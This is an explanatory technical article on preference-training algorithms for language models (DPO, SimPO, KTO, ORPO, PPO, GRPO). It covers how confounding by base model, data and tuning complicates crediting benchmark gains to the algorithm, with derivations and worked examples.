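# Attributing alignment gains to training algorithms when data, base models and tuning differ

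## Preference training and the problem of crediting a gain

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. By then the model has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing, and usually to answer questions by training on worked examples. Developers then take pairs of responses to the same prompt, where a person or another model has judged one response to be better. They adjust the model to make it more likely to write responses like the better one. Much of a chat assistant's tone and helpfulness comes from this stage.

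Since 2023, researchers have published many algorithms for preference training, and a paper that introduces a new one typically reports that it beats older ones. But the models compared often also differ in their pretrained starting model, their training data, or how carefully researchers chose their training settings. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write that the literature is fragmented and that it is difficult to isolate the design choices that drive improvements. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes further, arguing that the choice among DPO-like algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data. Judging such claims requires some knowledge of what the algorithms do and how researchers score the results.

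### From base model to preference training

A base model is a pretrained language model from which later training starts. It has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. When Lambert prompted the base model of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, federal funds for religious organizations and scraps of web-page metadata. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

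Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, training minimizes the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response. Researchers call the model $\pi_\theta$ the "policy".

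When a model is trained by imitation, the loss has no term for responses it should avoid. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a 350-million-parameter model on only the better responses from a dialogue dataset and tracked the probabilities of both the better and the worse ones. Both rose together, so the model had learned what dialogue looks like without learning which responses people prefer.

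Preference pairs supply the contrast. Each consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (for "winning" and "losing"). In the classic recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022, developers first use the pairs to fit a reward model $r_\phi(x,y)$, a network with parameters $\phi$ that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write its loss as

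$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(\delta)\big],\qquad \delta=r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l).$$

Here $\delta$ is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset of pairs, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The formula assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that someone prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between the two responses' rewards. The chance is 50% when the rewards are equal and rises to 88% when the first response's reward is higher by 2. The loss is low when the reward model gives high probability to the judgements that annotators made.

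The policy then trains to earn high reward without straying too far from where it began. That starting point is the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the SFT model. Write $h(y)$ for $\log[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$, the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become since training began. The objective is then

$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(y)\big].$$

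Both averages run over prompts $x$ from the dataset and responses $y$ that the model generates during training. The second average, of $h(y)$, is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, so the second term penalizes moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ (beta) sets the weight of the penalty. A large beta keeps the model near its starting point. Without the penalty, the policy can start to produce text on which the reward model was never accurate, or repeat a handful of high-scoring answers.

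Text comes in discrete tokens, so developers cannot simply differentiate this objective. They instead use reinforcement learning, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO). The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, limiting the size of each step. A value model, an extra network typically about as large as the model being trained, predicts the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, removes the value model. It samples a group of answers to each question and credits each answer with the difference between its reward and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Both methods are online, which means they learn from responses the model generates during training.

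The scale of these stages varies widely between recipes. InstructGPT used around 10,000 examples for SFT, and Tülu 3 used around a million, by Lambert's account. Some 2026 recipes are more elaborate still. Their developers train a set of specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to learn from all of them. Kimi K3 learned from nine specialists and Nemotron 3 Ultra from more than ten. Preference training is one of many steps in building such a model.

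### DPO and its variants

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model and with sampling during training. Rafailov and colleagues showed, by rewriting the reward in terms of the policy, that one can train directly on the pairs. For a single pair the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big]\Big).$$

The symbols have the same meanings as before. Training lowers the average of this loss over the dataset. Beta scales the difference between the two logarithms, $h(y_w)$ for the chosen response and $h(y_l)$ for the rejected one. DPO is an offline method because the dataset stays fixed.

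Before the first update, the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the gap between the two changes is 10, the quantity inside $\sigma$ is 1, and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on this gap, so it would also fall to 0.31 if the log-probability of the chosen response dropped by 5 and that of the rejected response dropped by 15.

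Most later offline methods change part of this formula. Below, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, and each loss is again for a single example.

**IPO** (identity preference optimization) sets a target for the gap, where DPO always gains by widening it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\Big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2.$$

The setting $\tau$ serves the same purpose as beta. According to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024), IPO's inventors were concerned that DPO could put all its probability on single responses because it has no learned reward model to restrain it. With $\tau = 0.1$, the target gap is 5. The gap for the pair in the example above is larger than that, so the next update narrows it.

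**SimPO** (simple preference optimization), from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drops the reference policy, uses the average log-probability per token, and requires the chosen response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big]-\gamma\Big),\qquad \ell(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}.$$

**KTO** (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, needs no pairs, only a label of good or bad on each response:

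$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(h(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is good,}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-h(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which in practice the algorithm estimates from each batch. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the influence of good and bad examples, respectively.

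**ORPO** (odds ratio preference optimization) starts from the base model and merges SFT and preference training into one loss, again with no reference policy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\Big(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\Big),\qquad p(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}.$$

The first term is imitation of the chosen response; the second raises its odds relative to the rejected one, with weight $\lambda$.

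The scale of beta differs across these formulas. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta between 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, while Ethayarajh and colleagues find that 0.1 works well for KTO in most cases. The scale can also differ between two ways of writing the same method. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write IPO with beta inside the square and a target of 1, so a beta of 0.1 gives a target gap of 10, double the gap under the formula above.

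### The common tests

Researchers who compare these methods tend to use the same few tests. One of them, AlpacaEval 2, has 805 questions drawn from five datasets. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's response to each question with its own, and the tested model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Because AI judges tend to favor longer answers, many papers also report the length-controlled win rate from *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), which corrects for this bias. The correction can be large. In leaderboard figures that Meng and colleagues reproduce, a DPO-trained Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters leads Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus by almost nine points on the raw win rate (37.9% to 29.1%), but the two are about level on the length-controlled rate (40.3% to 40.5%).

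Arena-Hard works the same way with 500 technical problem-solving questions. GPT-4 Turbo is again the judge, and the baseline is an earlier version of GPT-4.

GSM8K (grade-school math word problems) and MATH (competition math problems) can be scored without a judge because each problem has a definite answer. The score is the percentage correct. The 7-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeekMath* reached 88.2% on GSM8K and 51.7% on MATH after GRPO.

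One algorithm's lead over another can vary widely between tests. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same SFT model with DPO and with KTO, KTO led by 13.5 points on GSM8K and by 0.4 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores are also noisy. If each AlpacaEval question were a plain win or loss, a model with a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 1.8 points from the choice of 805 questions alone, not counting variation between training runs.

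### What a score depends on

For a given test, write a model's score as

$$S = f(a,d,b,t)+\varepsilon,$$

where $a$ is the algorithm, $d$ the training data, $b$ the base model, $t$ the tuning, and $\varepsilon$ the noise from random seeds and the sample of questions. The effect of replacing an old algorithm $a_0$ with a new one $a_1$ is the change in score when only the algorithm changes:

$$\Delta(d,b,t)=f(a_1,d,b,t)-f(a_0,d,b,t).$$

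A comparison between two finished models usually measures something else. Leaving out the noise, the difference between their scores is

$$f(a_1,d_1,b_1,t_1)-f(a_0,d_0,b_0,t_0)=\Delta(d_1,b_1,t_1)+\big[f(a_0,d_1,b_1,t_1)-f(a_0,d_0,b_0,t_0)\big].$$

The bracketed term is what the old algorithm would have gained from the new model's data, base model and tuning. Any factor that contributes to it is a confounder, meaning that it differs along with the algorithm and also affects the score. Such confounding tends to favour new methods, since their inventors can start from newer base models and datasets than the inventors of older methods had.

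The choice of starting model can easily affect a score more than the choice of training algorithm. Meng and colleagues report length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores for two publicly available chat models of similar size before any further preference training. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 51.1% and Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 26.0%, a difference of 25 points. Replacing DPO with SimPO on the Llama model raised its score by only 4.4 points, from 40.3% to 44.7%.

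Published tables often mix the two kinds of difference. Hong and colleagues, who also ran controlled comparisons on smaller models, compared their ORPO models with others on the AlpacaEval leaderboard. Mistral-ORPO-α, with 7 billion parameters, had a raw win rate of 11.33% on AlpacaEval 2, against 4.96% for Meta's Llama-2 Chat of the same size. The two models differ in base, data and algorithm. When both models used Llama 2 as the base, ORPO's lead fell from 6.4 points to 4.5, though the training data still differed. The closest comparison is with Zephyr β, whose developers had used DPO on the same Mistral base and the same preference dataset, UltraFeedback, after SFT on another dataset. ORPO led by 0.34 points. Some of the drop in ORPO's lead may come from the change in the competing algorithm, since Llama-2 Chat's developers had used reinforcement learning and Zephyr's had used DPO. But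 when Hong and colleagues kept ORPO and changed only the data, using a cleaned version of UltraFeedback, the score rose to 12.20%, a larger gain than ORPO's lead over Zephyr. Both differences are smaller than the standard error of a single score in that table, which is about one point.

Holding $t$ fixed is complicated because different methods can work best with different settings. Ethayarajh and colleagues find that the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for KTO is usually 2 to 10 times the best one for DPO, so giving both methods the same learning rate handicaps at least one of them. It is fairer to interpret "equal tuning" as an equal tuning budget, in which researchers try the same number of settings for each method and report the best result for each.

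Researchers must also decide what to include in $a$. PPO needs a reward model and a set of prompts for the policy to answer during training, and DPO needs neither. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore splits preference training into four components: the preference data, the learning algorithm, the reward model and the policy's training prompts. A better reward model could raise PPO's score with no change to the algorithm. ORPO raises a similar problem because its loss includes the SFT term. Comparing ORPO trained from a base model with DPO trained from an SFT model means comparing two pipelines, and a difference may come from the separate SFT stage as much as from the odds ratio.

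### A two-by-two example

Suppose that an old method on a weak base model scores 50 and a new method on a strong base model scores 60. Both the method and the base have changed, and nobody has trained the other two combinations. Here is one way in which they could have turned out:

| | Weak base | Strong base |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 59 |
| New method | 51 | 60 |

The new method adds 1 point on either base, and the strong base adds 9 points under either method. The ten-point gain splits cleanly, and nine tenths of the credit belongs to the base. But the same two published scores also fit this table:

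| | Weak base | Strong base |
|---|---|---|
| Old method | 50 | 57 |
| New method | 48 | 60 |

Now suppose the new method lowers the score by 2 points on the weak base and raises it by 3 on the strong one. The method and the base interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other, so no single number is "the effect of the algorithm". The average over the two bases, half a point, describes neither. Changing one thing at a time doesn't settle how to divide the ten-point gain from changing both, because the answer depends on the order. Changing the method first gives it −2 and the base +12, whereas changing the base first gives the base +7 and the method +3. A careful author would report the method's effect separately for each base.

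The published scores of 50 and 60 are consistent with both tables and with many others. Two more training runs would settle the matter if scores were exact, but scores are noisy, and the noise affects estimates of interactions most. If four independent scores each have a standard error of 1.8 points, the effect of the method on one base has a standard error of 2.5 points. The interaction is the difference between two such effects, and its standard error is 3.5 points, so the five-point interaction in the example could not be distinguished from chance. In practice, the models answer the same questions, which cancels some of the noise, but variation between training runs adds more.

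Ethayarajh and colleagues applied KTO and DPO to two families of base models without a preceding SFT stage. KTO did better on Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion. They found no significant difference on the Pythia family, and they suggest that KTO's advantage requires a base model of some minimum capacity. Such an interaction between algorithm and base model is plausible, but a significant gap in one family and an insignificant gap in another do not by themselves establish that the two gaps differ. KTO and DPO were competitive in both families when SFT came first, so the effect may also depend on the earlier training stage.

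### Reproduction, replication and ablation

Three kinds of follow-up experiment can help assess a reported gain, and writers sometimes use their names interchangeably. One is reproduction, which means repeating the experiment with the same code, data, base model and settings, or at least running the released model through the same test again. A reproduction remeasures an existing cell in the tables above. If it succeeds, it shows that the original number was not due to a mistake or a lucky seed, but it does not remove any confounding, because it repeats the same comparison with the same confounders.

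Replicating a result in a new setup means comparing the same algorithms again under different conditions, such as another base model or dataset. If the new method wins again, the claim that the algorithm caused the gain becomes more general. If it does not, the original result may still be correct for its own setup, and the failure may be the first sign that the algorithm's advantage depends on the setup.

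An ablation removes or changes one component of a method and holds the others fixed. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point $z_0$ from the KTO loss, GSM8K accuracy fell from 53.5% to 49.5%. Nothing else in the recipe changed, including the SFT model and the preference data, so the drop is good evidence that $z_0$ contributes to KTO's score in that setup. It is not evidence that KTO beats a well-tuned DPO, because testing that would require a separate DPO run with a comparable tuning budget.

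## What theory says about how much the objectives differ

PPO with a reward model and DPO are very different procedures, but under certain assumptions they have the same solution. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from the KL-penalized objective that PPO maximizes. When the two methods give different results, the explanation should lie in the assumptions behind that derivation.

### Deriving DPO

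Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r(x,y)$. The policy should maximize the average of $r(x,y)-\beta h(y)$ over its own responses. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Responses with high reward gain probability, and the normalizing term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

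$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

With this expression in place of $r$, the objective for any policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)-\beta h(y)\big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

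Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big).$$

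DPO puts the trainable policy in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizes the probability of the annotators' judgements. Its loss is therefore the same one the classic recipe uses to train its reward model, with $\beta h(y)$ as the reward.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 0.1 and 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of about 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. Calculating $\beta h(y)$ from these gives −0.077, 0.023 and 0.123. Each value is 0.077 below the true reward, so the differences in $\beta h(y)$ between responses equal the differences in true reward.

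The missing constant doesn't matter because adding an amount that depends only on the prompt to every reward changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues proved that $\beta h(y)$ can represent any reward function up to such an amount, provided the reference policy gives every response a positive probability.

### When the optimum is shared

DPO and reward-based training arrive at the same, correct policy only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data covers the relevant responses, the policy can express the optimum, and both training runs reach it.

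Real preferences can violate Bradley–Terry. As Raheja and Pochhi note, people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no reward function fits such a cycle. Minimizing the loss then balances the errors on different pairs according to how often each pair appears in the data. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a unique optimum for general preferences if every response has some chance of being sampled. That optimum generally has no explicit formula, while IPO's does. A reward model trained with the same loss on the same pairs would strike the same balance, so a violation of Bradley–Terry does not by itself make DPO and PPO differ. But when Bradley–Terry is violated, changing how pairs are sampled can change the optimum.

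Poor data coverage is more likely to make the objectives differ. Suppose the reference probabilities of three responses are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the dataset compares only the first two. A policy with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.15, 0.05 and 0.8, because the first response is three times as probable as the second in both. But the second policy's KL divergence from the reference is about eight times as large. Reinforcement learning calculates the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so it would discourage the move to the third response unless the reward model scored that response highly. Raheja and Pochhi cite a general theorem by Song and colleagues, which shows that offline methods such as DPO and IPO need data that cover the responses of every candidate policy, while online reinforcement learning needs coverage only of the optimal policy's responses.

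Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two approaches have the same optima for any number of preference pairs, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions and the policy can express the optimum. If the policy cannot express the optimum, the two approaches may reach different approximations because they measure closeness differently.

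Any gap between DPO and PPO that is larger than noise must therefore come from a failed assumption, online data or tuning. However, online data should make no difference at the exact optimum if a reward model trained on the same pairs as DPO labels it. If people label the new responses, the PPO run has received extra preference data, which confounds the comparison.

### Families of offline losses

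Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, treat preference learning as a classification problem: given two responses, predict which one the annotator chose. Write $\rho=h(y_w)-h(y_l)$ for the gap in the DPO formula. Their family consists of all losses of the form

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\beta\rho)\big],$$

where $f$ is a convex function that slopes downward at zero. The logistic function $f(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$ gives DPO, the squared function $f(z)=(z-1)^2$ gives IPO, and the hinge function $f(z)=\max(0,1-z)$ gives an older method called SLiC. Other classification losses from the statistics literature give methods that nobody had named.

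Tang and colleagues proved that, for each $f$, the offline optimum equals the optimal KL-penalized policy for a reward model trained with the same $f$. This extends the DPO result to the whole family, but it does not make DPO and IPO equivalent to each other, because different choices of $f$ lead to different rewards. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another with probability $p$. Minimizing the expected loss for that pair gives

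$$\beta\rho=\log\frac{p}{1-p}\;\;\text{for DPO},\qquad \beta\rho=2p-1\;\;\text{for IPO}.$$

When $p$ is close to 50%, DPO's gap is twice IPO's, so doubling DPO's beta makes them equal. The ratio rises to 2.3 at 80% and 4.7 at 99%. If annotators always agree, DPO's gap grows without limit while IPO's stops at $1/\beta$. No single rescaling of beta makes the gaps equal on every pair, but the mismatch is modest unless preferences are nearly unanimous.

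Tang and colleagues trained models on a summarization task with several losses from the family, each at a range of betas, and judged the results with an 11-billion-parameter preference model. For every loss, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, and peak quality was similar across losses. The best beta was about 1 for the squared loss and about 10 for most of the others. Comparing the losses at one shared beta could therefore have made one look clearly better, even though they perform similarly when beta is tuned for each.

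The losses in this family also share a weakness. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) studies a wider family, which includes variants of DPO that replace the KL divergence with another measure. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal on some prompts and poor on others. The paper proves, under mild assumptions, that if minimizing any of these losses improves the policy on the poor prompts, it makes the policy worse on the ideal ones. For DPO and IPO, this is because the gap $\rho$ is zero when the policy equals the reference, and for almost any preference data a nonzero gap gives a lower loss. Switching from one of these losses to another cannot remove the problem, although the theorem does not quantify the damage.

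### Pairwise and pointwise losses

All the losses in Tang's family are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between two scores. Pointwise losses have a separate term for each response. KTO is pointwise if one treats its reference point $z_0$ as fixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues give a gradient argument for why the distinction could matter.

Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ be the scores of the chosen and rejected responses; for DPO these are $\beta h(y_w)$ and $\beta h(y_l)$. A pairwise loss has the form $\phi(r_w-r_l)$. Its derivatives with respect to $r_w$ and $r_l$ are $\phi'$ and $-\phi'$, which add up to zero, so shifting both scores by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. A pointwise loss has the form $\psi_+(r_w)+\psi_-(r_l)$, and its derivatives add up to $\psi_+'(r_w)+\psi_-'(r_l)$, which is usually not zero.

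ASFT (aligned supervised fine-tuning) uses the pointwise loss $-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l)$. If the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one scores 1, the order is already right, but the derivatives add up to $0.95-1+0.73=0.68$. Training can therefore reduce the loss by lowering both scores by the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking. With the logistic pairwise loss, the derivatives are −0.12 and 0.12, which sum to zero, so the same shift leaves the loss unchanged.

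Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pointwise training uses some of a model's capacity to remove differences in average score between prompts, leaving less for ranking hard pairs. They tested the idea with tiny neural networks on 2,000 synthetic pairs. When both responses received the same bonus on half of the prompts, pairwise losses ranked held-out pairs more accurately in networks with three hidden units. This advantage disappeared in networks with more than four hidden units, and without the bonus there was no difference at any size. The mechanism could therefore cause differences between language models trained with the two kinds of loss, but its effect depends on the model's capacity and the data. The gradient argument also assumes that scores can be adjusted freely, whereas in a real network an update that changes the gap between two scores can shift both as a side effect.

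### GRPO as a contrastive method

The resemblances extend to reinforcement learning. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, argue that GRPO is at heart an online form of DPO. Consider tasks with a definite answer, where a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Suppose that 4 of 16 sampled answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a credit of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Averaging over the group, and leaving out the KL penalty and PPO's limit on step size, the update is

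$$\sqrt{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}\;\big(\bar g_+-\bar g_-\big),$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of correct answers, and $\bar g_+$ and $\bar g_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probabilities of correct and wrong answers. The DPO update for one pair is

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\rho)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

Both updates raise the probability of better responses relative to worse ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) states as a theorem that, with rewards of 0 or 1 and no limit on step size, the two gradients are built from the same pairwise differences and differ only in their positive weights.

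DPO and GRPO can end up with different policies even though their updates share a form, because they weight their training data differently and GRPO is online while DPO is offline. DPO's factor $\sigma(-\beta\rho)$ is 0.5 at the start of training and, with $\beta=0.1$, falls to 0.05 once the gap $\rho$ reaches 30, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly soon contribute little to the update. GRPO's weight is largest when half the answers are correct and zero when all are correct or all are wrong.

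To test their account, Wu and colleagues cut the group from 16 answers to 2, which should severely degrade GRPO's performance if it depends on an accurate estimate of the average reward. The smaller groups retained 98.1% of the performance with an eighth of the sampled answers and 21% of the training time. This is good evidence that GRPO works mainly through the contrast between right and wrong answers, but not that offline DPO would match it, since both versions in the experiment learned from fresh samples.

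### The case for online training

Swamy and colleagues cite a series of comparisons, including one by Xu and colleagues (2024), in which online training did better than offline training. This is unexpected because the equivalence results seem to suggest that sampling new responses should not help. The reward model that scores those responses learned from the same pairs that DPO uses, and processing data cannot create new information about what people prefer.

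They looked for the cause in a summarization experiment with Pythia models. The policies and reward models started from the same SFT checkpoint and learned from the same preference pairs. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. The loss, hyperparameters and number of training steps matched those of offline DPO, which they had tuned at length. Online DPO still clearly outperformed offline DPO across three seeds, with GPT-4o as the judge. Since only the training pairs differed, the choice of loss cannot explain the gap.

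Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations for this advantage. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, which suggests that extra samples don't help simply by making optimization easier. A round of online training still improved the offline DPO model when the data was narrow, with all the preference pairs coming from the SFT policy. This counts against the explanation that reward models benefit only from more varied data.

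Swamy and colleagues found that reward models predicted held-out preferences better than policies whose log-probabilities were used as rewards, even though both had the same starting point and data. They attribute this to a generation-verification gap, meaning that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger reward models did. If neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complex ones, a reward model can become accurate on a dataset too small to train a good policy directly. Reinforcement learning then has to search only the policies that are optimal for some simple reward model, while offline training searches all policies.

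On this account, online training helps by reducing the preference data needed, and it should help less on tasks where judging an answer is as hard as writing one. Swamy and colleagues present this explanation as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, and these experiments cover only one task.

The benefit may not require online sampling. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang (2026) ran controlled experiments on iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on newly generated data, and identified its explicit preference model as a key reason it outperforms offline DPO. Zhang then designed an offline method that first trains such a model and uses its predicted probabilities as targets for the policy. If this method works as well as the theory behind it suggests, some of the gain credited to online reinforcement learning in comparisons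 comes from the separate preference model.

Zhang also proved a tighter bound on the new method's error than on DPO's. A bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't give its actual size, so the method with the tighter bound can still score lower on a benchmark. The equivalence theorems describe exact optima, whereas real training runs stop after a limited number of steps on a limited number of pairs. For such runs, the theory is compatible with a difference between DPO and PPO of half a point or of ten points.

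## Comparisons in the papers that introduce a method

The case for a new loss therefore rests on experiments, and its inventors usually run the first ones. They pick a starting model and a preference dataset, train with the new loss and with half a dozen or more older ones, and report win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The 2024 evaluation of SimPO by Meng and colleagues became a template for such papers. Its base models and judge are now old, but papers from 2025 reuse its setups, datasets and search ranges.

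### The SimPO evaluation

Meng and colleagues used two model families, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a Base and an Instruct setup. For the Base setups, they ran SFT on the pretrained model with the dialogue dataset UltraChat-200k, then trained it on the preference pairs in UltraFeedback. For the Instruct setups, they started from the chat model that Mistral or Meta had released. They generated five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt with that model and used the reward model PairRM to pick the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. By their account, every method within a setup started from the same checkpoint and was trained on the same pairs.

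The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates for DPO and SimPO, followed by SimPO's lead in points on three measures.

| Setup | DPO | SimPO | Length-controlled lead | Raw lead | Arena-Hard lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 6.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |

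The SimPO abstract reports a lead over DPO of up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Each figure is the largest lead in its column of the results table, and the two come from different models. SimPO led DPO in all twelve comparisons, but the smallest lead, on Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, could be noise. The 95% intervals there overlap, at 30.3 to 34.8 for DPO and 32.0 to 35.9 for SimPO.

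### What the ablations isolate

Meng and colleagues trained intermediate versions on the Mistral models that introduce SimPO's three changes to DPO (normalizing for length, removing the reference policy and adding a target margin) one at a time. The scores are again length-controlled win rates.

| Loss | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length normalization | 21.0 | 21.7 |
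| The same, without the reference policy | 16.8 | 30.9 |
| The same, with a target margin (SimPO) | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Length normalization and dropping the reference policy each have opposite effects on Mistral-Base and Mistral-Instruct. On Mistral-Base, length normalization alone raises DPO to within half a point of SimPO. Dropping the reference policy then lowers the score by 4.2 points, and adding the margin raises it by 4.7. On Mistral-Instruct, normalization lowers DPO's score by 5.1 points, and dropping the reference policy raises it by 9.2.

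The paper's explanation is that normalization helps DPO when the data has a length bias to correct. The chosen responses in UltraFeedback tend to be longer than the rejected ones, whereas the pairs that Mistral-Instruct generated for its own training have similar lengths. The explanation is plausible, but the starting models differ too.

These results also bear on Meng and colleagues' explanation for SimPO's success. DPO's reward compares the policy with a reference, but the policy generates text without one. They found that the trained model gave the rejected response the higher average log-probability in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's reward ranked correctly. SimPO removes this mismatch by using the average log-probability as the reward. Yet on Mistral-Base, DPO with length normalization does almost as well as SimPO, even though it keeps the reference policy and therefore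 a mismatch. The Mistral-Instruct results fit the explanation better. The comparison also assumes that every intermediate loss had good settings, but the paper's list of search ranges does not cover those losses.

### Inherited baselines

Meng and colleagues released their trained models, including many of the baselines. This saved later researchers a lot of work, and it also made one group's training runs the standard of comparison for others.

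For its ORPO baseline in the Mistral-Base setup, the SimPO evaluation used Mistral-ORPO-β, a model that Hong and colleagues had already trained and released. They had started from the pretrained model and used the cleaned version of UltraFeedback, so this baseline differs from the other models in the comparison in more than its loss function.

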